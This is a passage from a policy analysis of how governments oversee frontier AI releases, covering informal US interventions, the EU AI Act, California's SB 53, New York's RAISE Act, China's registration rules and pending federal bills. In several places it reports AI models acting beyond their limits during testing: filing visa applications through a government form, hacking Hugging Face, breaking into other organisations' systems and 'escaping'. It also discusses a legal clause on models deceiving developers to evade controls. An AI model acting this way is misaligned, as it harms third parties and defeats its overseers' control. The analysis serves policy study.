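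OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies on 26 June. Accounts differ on who chose them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which suggests that OpenAI drew up the list and passed it on. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had to approve each customer, a restriction OpenAI had not expected. The accounts could both be true if OpenAI proposed the names and officials cleared them, which would mean that officials had a veto.

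OpenAI complied, but wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It accepted the limit as the surest way to a broad release within weeks. OpenAI assessed the model as below its "critical" threshold for cyber capability. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not assemble a complete working attack without help. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Officials evidently applied their own threshold, which developers could not look up.

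By 26 June OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month, close to the 30 days in the executive order. It then waited another 12 days for officials to agree to a public release, although its first customers already had the model. The order has no provision for this second wait. On 8 July the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank.

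### The Super Intelligence Force

On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models, during testing, had filed 19 visa applications in August and one in May through a public form on the department's website. The department had processed none of them, and the model had not broken into any of its systems. The next day news emerged that the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI, was requiring all AI companies to disclose and remedy such incidents. The Force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, according to an Axios report relayed by Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. It specified no penalty or means of enforcement, and Aydogan's account identifies no law behind the demand. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls the demand a rare effort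 by the administration to exert more power over developers.

The demand is for disclosure and is not a licence, but it shows officials using the language of legal duty without citing a law. A duty with no statute or penalty behind it would not normally bind anyone, but every other developer knew that Anthropic had lost two products for 19 days that summer after officials decided it had handled a problem badly. The Force's leaders warned that week that late notification and inadequate fixes "will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

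The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. Jay Clayton leads the Force with Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael. Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build the reporting system, which should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the September accord. The Force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, on biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and on "model control and accountability". According to a White House account, the Force did not discuss new laws or rules at the first meeting.

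### The argument that this is a licence

The argument assumes that the government can seriously harm a developer whenever it likes. The June order is good evidence for this. The Commerce Department acted within three days of the launch, without a hearing, and Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place or was required (S&P Global (2026)). Other agencies have such power too. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that in February the defence department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the designation an unconstitutional abuse of power, so the courts set some limit, but a company may suffer considerable harm before a judge rules.

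The next premise is that developers know this. The Brennan Center thinks they are well aware that going ahead without the government's approval could bring legal and financial backlash. The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI took note of what had happened to Anthropic. Neither organisation has inside knowledge of the companies, but it would be strange if OpenAI had missed the shutdown of its main rival's best model.

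Critics conclude from these premises that developers will seek consent before they release a model, and they point to GPT-5.6. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker. Axios's source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the order against Anthropic, so fear of a similar order can't have started the consultation. But that fear may well explain why OpenAI accepted the result. Altman posted that the company had planned an open launch and changed course at the government's request.

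Critics on the right reached the same conclusion as those on the left. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay published by the centre-right Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the executive order set up a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Its main complaint is that nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements for a licence. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, described an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in comments to Politico relayed by PYMNTS.

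Developers may cooperate out of self-interest as well as fear. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that large developers benefit because they help the government design the process and choose the trusted partners, while small competitors without connections in Washington can do neither. This account fits the companies' mild reaction to the executive order better than it fits OpenAI's public complaint three weeks later. Developers may also face a milder pressure. Ropes & Gray points out that voluntary frameworks tend to become standards of care once most of an industry has joined, and a company that stays out then risks its reputation even if no official threatens it.

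### The replies

Defenders of the framework can first cite the executive order's statement that it creates no licensing requirement. Just Security adds that the order could not lawfully have created one, since it invokes no statute and courts would quickly have blocked it. But the disclaimer does not affect powers under other laws, and Commerce used one of them ten days after Trump signed the order. The disclaimer is therefore a good answer to the claim that the framework itself is a licence, but it does little to answer critics who mean the whole system around it.

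A better reply is that the government has rarely intervened. The publicly known cases are one export-control order, one request about GPT-5.6, and a request in the autumn to withhold new models from Britain. A licence would apply to every model in its class, whereas most American models reach the market without any known objection from the government. Axios's source said similarly that officials were responding to the capability of these particular models and had not become stricter in general. If there is a de facto licence, then, it covers only the few most capable models. Even for those models, the low number of interventions is hard to interpret, because a government rarely has to carry out a threat that works. The clearest test would be a developer releasing such a model over the government's open objection without suffering any consequences, but no such case is publicly known.

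Defenders also argue that national security powers existed long before this administration, and that any government would use them against a product it considered dangerous. The Center for American Progress partly agrees, accepting that the June action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. The America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration, argues that the executive order formalised what the industry was already doing. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, for instance, gave vetted cyber defenders a model before its public release. Staged release does predate the order, but in those earlier programmes the developer decided who took part and when the stage ended.

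Not all critics of the arrangement find it too coercive. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, faults the order for creating a useful framework but not making it mandatory. Her criticism is compatible with the charge of a de facto licence, because the framework may be too weak to bind a reluctant developer while the powers outside it are too unpredictable.

### Whether the June order was lawful

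The reply about existing powers holds only if those powers apply here. The main legal doubt is whether letting a customer abroad use a model counts as exporting it. When that customer sends Fable 5 a prompt, the answer crosses the border but the weights stay on a server. Under the export rules, releasing technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt is not such a release, because BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology doesn't by itself reveal it. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treat remote use of cloud software as outside export control. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think BIS lacks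 it.

Lutnick's order also applied the military intelligence rule to the citizens of every foreign country, although the rule concerns particular countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown calls that step "without precedent". In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute sets for identifying an emerging technology. They also asked whether it had measured other companies' models against the same standard.

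The government has arguments too. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give the finding of a risk from foreign military intelligence a factual basis. According to the Harvard essay, the department will probably rely on distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. If distillation can copy a model's abilities, access to the answers begins to look like access to the technology. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay's counterargument is an analogy with object code, the form of a program that computers run. The rules on releases to foreigners in the United States exclude object code, even though a skilled engineer can work back from it to source code. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested another argument, that individual outputs count as controlled technology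 when they contain information needed to make a controlled item. But Lutnick's letter targeted the models and mentioned no particular outputs.

The critics seem to have the better case on ordinary customers. The order has a stronger legal basis for Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights, since even the Harvard essay describes access to weights as probably a release. A court may never settle the matter. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, and the department withdrew the controls a week later. American courts usually decline to rule on an order that is no longer in force, unless the government is likely to repeat it. Until a court rules, the possibility that the department has this power can continue to deter developers.

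### How a statutory licence would differ

Under a licensing statute, a developer would also need permission, perhaps for more models than now. The differences lie in how the government decides.

| | The 2026 interventions | A typical statutory licence |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Unpublished. Developers learned that "Mythos-like" capability was a concern. | A law or regulator publishes what a model must satisfy. |
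| Deadline | None for lifting the order on Anthropic or for agreeing to GPT-5.6's public release. | The authority has a fixed time to decide. |
| Appeal | Lutnick's letter of 30 June provides for no notice, hearing or appeal if Commerce reimposes the controls. A lawsuit is possible. | The authority gives reasons, and the developer can challenge them. |
| Equal treatment | Anthropic got an order with criminal penalties and OpenAI a request. Models that could reproduce the Amazon findings stayed on sale. | One test applies to every model above the threshold. |

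A statutory licence also protects the company that holds it. Before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic spent weeks working with the US government to test the model's safeguards by attacking them, but this did not prevent the shutdown three days after launch. A licence would have let Anthropic insist that the government show grounds for revoking it. A developer can now satisfy CAISI and still face objections from the Commerce Department or the White House, which may be why Lutnick wanted every relevant part of government to approve GPT-5.6.

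Secrecy makes unequal treatment hard to detect. Officials briefed invited companies on the finished framework on 4 August, but other companies did not learn its contents, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The campaign group Protect Democracy sued four government offices on 1 September for the framework, its legal basis and the names of the participants (Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that names its own party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the other party's. There is no evidence that anyone has tried this, but the public would have no way of knowing. An essay in Tech Policy Press describes reviewing frontier models before release as reasonable in principle but raises the concern that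 White House discretion will become the permanent system.

Discretion has practical advantages. Officials could respond to the Amazon report in days and reverse themselves within three weeks, while a statute with a badly drawn threshold might take years to amend. A statute also doesn't guarantee everything in the right-hand column of the table. Congress could exempt an AI regulator from ordinary procedure to let it keep up with the technology, and developers would then have a legal duty to seek permission without much protection in return. Anthropic still prefers a statute after experiencing the informal version. On the night it shut down Fable 5, it wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

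## Mandatory rules already in force

Binding rules on advanced AI models already apply in the European Union, California and China. New York has enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. The EU and the two American states rely on developers to assess their own models and disclose information to regulators, the public or both. None of the three makes a developer wait for a government test before releasing a model. China does require clearance, but its review mainly covers the content a public service produces.

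### Which models the EU's AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers many uses of AI and has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. The strictest duties in that chapter apply to models "with systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU that comes from a model's very high capabilities.

Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. A common rule of thumb estimates the total as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take about 10^25 operations.

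This threshold is much easier to apply than the American one because a developer can work out the number of operations before training starts, whereas the NSA's tests are classified. But computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and better training methods get more capability out of the same number of operations. Article 51 therefore requires the European Commission to update the threshold when necessary. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold.

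A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For a planned training run, the notification could be due months before release. The developer can argue in its notification that the model is not among the most capable or poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties still apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

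The Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Releasing the weights openly does not exempt the developer of a model with systemic risk. But a company avoids these duties for any model it keeps out of Europe altogether.

### What developers must do, and how the Code helps them show it

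Article 55 gives the developer of a model with systemic risk four duties:

- It must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, such as attempts to get past its safeguards.
- It must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise from developing the model.
- It must report serious incidents and possible remedies to the AI Office "without undue delay".
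- It must protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attackers.

These duties require testing, but the article sets no pass mark and leaves the testing to the developer, so two developers could run quite different tests and both comply.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail. Independent experts drafted it, and developers can choose whether to sign. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter applies only to those with systemic risk. A company that signs the safety and security chapter writes a framework stating which risks it would accept. It also prepares a report on each model, with its evaluation results, and normally gives the report to the AI Office by the day of release. The company should bring in independent outside evaluators unless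 the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

The Code also defines "without undue delay" in days. A signatory has two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Each period begins when the signatory learns that its model was involved.

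Developers must meet the underlying duties whether or not they sign the voluntary Code. A developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies by other means, and the Commission judges whether those means are adequate. Signatories have a clearer route to compliance, and under Article 101 the Commission takes their commitments in the Code into account when it sets a fine. European technical standards are eventually meant to take over the Code's role.

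Most of the relevant developers have signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta signed none of it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Act still binds Meta. If Meta trained a model above the threshold and sold it in Europe, Article 55 would require the company to test for biological dangers, which the American executive order leaves out.

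### What the Commission can demand

The Commission can ask any developer of a general-purpose model for documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

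In July 2026, the Commission defined the extent of this access in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755. It can request the weights, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would record the evaluators' actions, so that the company can't learn the tests. The independent experts it appoints must declare their interests, and it checks whether they had contracts with any developer in the previous 12 months. On paper, this access is deeper than what CAISI's agreements are publicly known to provide, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses it.

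Under Article 93, the Commission may then request that a developer reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Ignoring a request can also lead to a fine. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for companies with worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3% of that turnover. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

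One provision of the July regulation comes closer to stopping a release. It lets the Commission order urgent interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission must have evidence that on its face shows a breach of the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage, for instance to health. A developer can release its model unless the Commission intervenes.

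The power may also be open to challenge. The Commission based the regulation on two clauses of the Act that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings on fines. Neither clause mentions keeping a model off the market, so a developer could argue that the Commission gave itself a power the legislature had not granted. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model's availability, and that the regulation only lets it act sooner.

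### Models that escape during testing

The accidents of summer 2026, when an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model broke into other organisations' systems during testing, showed that it is unclear when the Act starts to apply to a model. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) argues that the duties to evaluate models and report incidents may therefore not cover a model still in internal testing, the stage at which the escapes happened. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers have made the same objection to the Commission's inquiries.

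The text gives the Commission some basis for applying the duties before a model is released. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's "development", a word that would add little if the duties applied only after release. The Commission also counts some internal use as placing a model on the market, such as when a company needs the model to provide a service to others. The duty to notify can begin before training starts.

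The objection looks strong for a prototype that a company never sells or relies on for a service. It is weaker if the company later releases the same model in Europe, because the company must then have assessed the risks of developing the model. Only the Court of Justice can give a binding answer.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on schedule a year later. In between, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. When the amendment was still a proposal, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does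 the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out that it would not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models. Under an earlier grace period, general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Before the powers began, the Commission relied on developers to grant access voluntarily, much as Britain does. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic faced pressure to provide access to Mythos, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said at the time that from August the Commission would make sure it received access to Mythos "if needed".

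The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. His firm represents developers in dealings with the office, and he describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

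Accounts of who received the requests differ. Huxiu reports that they went to more than 30 companies besides OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Commission has not published a list, and its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests left out some developers already in close contact with it, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Both accounts could be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Virkkunen also sent a large batch of requests about copyright, which would concern many more companies than the few at the frontier.

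Regnier took a harder tone on 11 September, telling reporters that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioning model recalls as a last resort (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the escapes. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. That gave it more leverage, because developers can be fined for answering a formal request with incomplete or misleading information.

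As far as is publicly known, the office has not yet fined a developer, forced one to give it access to a model or taken a model off the market. This partly reflects the European Commission's stated method, which is to use technical talks with developers as its "first tool of choice" and keep the formal powers for cases where talks fail. It may also reflect a shortage of staff, since the power to demand a model's weights is of limited use without people who can analyse them. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Britain's AISI has a much larger technical staff but none of these powers. Lawfare cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

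### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble California's law. The two laws now share most of their definitions.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York), as amended |
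|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models | Training used more than 10^26 operations | Same |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same |
| Main documents | A published safety framework, and a report on each new model by the time of release | Broadly the same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred |
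| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Both American laws set a computing threshold ten times the EU's, so they don't cover some models that EU law classifies as having systemic risk. California counts the computing used for later fine-tuning and other retraining towards the total, so a model can cross the threshold after its first training run.

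Under SB 53, a large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a model poses a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. In its report on each new model, the developer summarises its assessments and how far outside evaluators took part. It can black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, and these partly cover the period before release.

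SB 53 doesn't prescribe any particular test or give officials access to a model, but it lets California penalise a large developer that breaks its own framework. Suppose a company promises in its framework not to release a model able to design a virus until two outside teams have tested the safeguards. If it releases such a model after only one team has finished, the state's attorney general can sue. The law thus makes the company's voluntary promise enforceable. The drawback is that a vague framework is safer for the company than a precise one, and the law does little to stop developers from being vague.

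California's definition of an incident is also narrow. A "critical safety incident" generally involves death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. A separate clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the deception clause applied. The EU Code seems better suited to such an accident because it directly covers serious cybersecurity breaches.

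New York came closer to restricting releases. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments removed that ban and cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million. Even under the original version, developers would have judged the risk themselves, without a government test, and faced penalties only afterward. The final Act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, so New York may gain more expertise than its disclosure rules alone would require.

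A $1 million penalty would hardly affect a developer with billions in revenue. Publicity may be the stronger sanction, because false or missing statements about catastrophic risk would interest journalists, investors and people suing the company. Other states are going further in some respects. Huxiu describes an Illinois measure that expressly regulates development as well as release.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

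Developers and their allies in Washington have tried to replace these laws with a single national policy, or to block them without a replacement. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1.

Trump then tried to act without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws, and asked for a draft statute that would override them. The order cannot repeal SB 53 or the RAISE Act by itself. A federal statute or an agency rule authorized by Congress can override state law, and a court can strike down a state law that conflicts with the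 Constitution.

The constitutional argument against disclosure laws is that they compel companies to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court accepted this argument against a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderate content such as hate speech. SB 53 is probably easier to defend, because it mostly asks for facts about a company's own product and safety procedures. Its requirement to explain what counts as an acceptable risk is harder to defend, because it comes closer to asking for an opinion.

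SB 53 also lets California accept a federal law, rule or guidance document on incident reporting if its standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer could then satisfy the state by reporting to the federal government. The reporting system that the White House's Super Intelligence Force is building might eventually qualify, but the government would first have to publish the system's terms.

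### China's clearance for public services

China already requires clearance before release. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in China and exempt models that a company develops without offering them to that public. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, the provider applies to the local branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and launches after registration. A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks to check, from content that threatens state power or "socialist values" to discrimination, commercial violations and breaches of privacy. At least 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions on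 a forbidden list. Little of this tests whether a model could hack a bank or help make a weapon. Regulators have registered hundreds of services, so a state can evidently run a clearance system on a large scale, but checking answers against a list is much easier than finding the most dangerous thing a model can do.

### The four questions answered

| Question | EU AI Act (systemic risk) | SB 53 | RAISE Act (from January 2027) | China's registration |
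|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer test the model? | Yes, including adversarial testing. The developer chooses the tests. | No particular test. A large developer must follow its own published framework for assessing risk. | Much as in California. | Yes, mainly for forbidden or harmful content. |
| Must it disclose what it found? | Yes, mostly to the Commission. | Yes, in public, with sensitive details removed. | Yes, in public, with similar exceptions. | Yes, to the regulator. |
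| Must it give a government access? | Yes, if the Commission requests it. | No. | No. | Yes, for checks before registration. |
| May the state stop the release? | No approval is needed. The Commission can restrict or recall a model, and claims an emergency power to keep one off the market. | No. | No. | Yes. A service that needs registration cannot launch without it. |

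## Bills that would require testing before release

In early December 2026 members of Congress had four main proposals for a federal law on testing frontier models before release. Only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers wait for permission to release a model. The FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act would let the government block a dangerous model without making every developer apply for a licence. The oldest proposal, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make developers take part in government testing before release but would set no pass mark.

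| | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Energy Department | New office in the Commerce Department | Commerce Department, including CAISI | New regulator in the Commerce Department |
| Who tests | The department, with outside assessors where feasible | Independent verification organisations | Government staff placed inside companies | Independent verification organisations |
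| Must release wait for approval? | No, but the developer must first join the programme | No | No general licence, but testing comes first and the model must meet federal standards | Yes |
| Stronger state laws | No express override | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold California uses. The testing would take place at the Energy Department. The department oversees the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so it has long experience with classified technical work.

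The department would test each model with attacks at least as strong as those it expects from real adversaries, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. It would then give the developer a formal report on the risks. A developer that refused to take part, or released a model without doing so, would be fined at least $1 million a day. A year of noncompliance would therefore cost at least $365 million, whereas California's penalty is at most $1 million per violation.

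Under the bill, a developer that cooperated fully could still release its model after an alarming report. The bill's text, on congress.wiki, requires a plan for Congress that recommends standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test results. Since testing methods are still unsettled, it makes some sense to collect results before deciding what a model must pass. But Congress would have to legislate again before anyone could block a release.

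### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released earlier in 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). They introduced the narrower bill in the House on 23 July with two more sponsors from each party (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

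The July text also starts at 10^26 operations, but a developer's duties grow with its size:

- Every frontier developer must publish a report on a new model before or when it deploys the model, and must report serious incidents.
- A "large" developer had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months. It must also publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly independent audit.
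- A "very large" developer passes $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. It must also retain an independent verification organisation, a private examiner licensed by the government.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the top tier contains roughly five companies. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better training methods produced a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, the Under Secretary could not bring it within the law. The European Commission, by contrast, can designate a model below its own threshold.

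The private examiner assesses the company continuously rather than clearing each model for release. It must judge whether the company's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of both. This standard could permit a lot of danger. Suppose a developer expects a model to bring $50 billion in benefits, and the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $10 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes.

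Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* defends this design because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute and draws on the industry's specialists. Its weakness is that the developer chooses its examiner, as it does under the September accord. The July text addresses this problem better than the accord does. An examiner must show that it is independent of the AI industry, and it can lose its licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the fault and the developer failed to fix it. This gives examiners a reason to report problems even against a client's wishes.

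#### Emergency orders

An examiner that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who can then suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the limits on this power in the July version. A provisional order lasts 45 days. A final order needs a written finding, must state the conditions for lifting it, and lasts 90 days unless a new finding is made to continue it. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to the federal courts in Washington. The penalty for violating an order is up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violation is a crime.

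Anthropic had none of these protections in June. The July text also makes this procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But the order against Anthropic cited the risk of foreign military intelligence services using its models. The Commerce Department could argue that export controls rest on different grounds and that it can still use them, so the bill might not prevent a similar order.

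The new office may also struggle to do its job. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong essay, notes that the July bill never mentions CAISI and creates the Under Secretary's post in a single definition. The Great American AI Act draft had offered $100 million a year for three years and special powers to hire technical experts. Without similar funding and hiring powers, the office would have to license examiners whose work its own staff might not be able to check.

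### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates it the strongest of the three recent bills. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Several of the accidents of 2026 happened during internal use, a stage this testing would cover.

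SAFE would require models to meet safety standards set by the government and would let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. This is close to an approval regime, but a model that had been tested and met the standards could be released unless the Secretary intervened. Under the MONITOR Act, a model would stay unreleased if the regulator did nothing.

CAISI could also require a developer to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, has suggested the milder step of making companies disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). A regulator would probably need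 that information before it could limit automated research.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes a bill that Jacobs calls "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws. The bill provides for civil penalties and would make developers liable when their models do unintended things that harm third parties. A company whose model broke into someone else's network could then face a claim from the victim as well as action by the regulator.

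Its main drawback is delay. The Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, regular testing would begin in December 2028, a month before the next president takes office.

### The MONITOR Act

Schiff, a Democrat from California, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill's name reflects his earlier support for independent monitors inside AI companies. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called them one of the most promising suggestions and wanted a law requiring every company to have them.

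The Act would bar developers from releasing an advanced model without approval. Independent verification organisations would test the models, as in the FRONTIER Act, and the Commerce regulator would decide whether to approve them. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalising what the Trump administration already does. The Act would go further in one respect, by covering every model in its class.

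The regulator's deadline matters more in this bill than in the others. Suppose a developer needs a decision by 1 March and the regulator is still waiting for a private laboratory's report. Under an emergency-order system the developer can release the model, but under a licensing system it has to wait, even if nobody has found anything wrong. Some licensing laws treat the regulator's silence after a fixed period as consent. This protects the applicant, but an understaffed office may then approve a dangerous model by missing a deadline.

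### Could an American approval regime survive in court?
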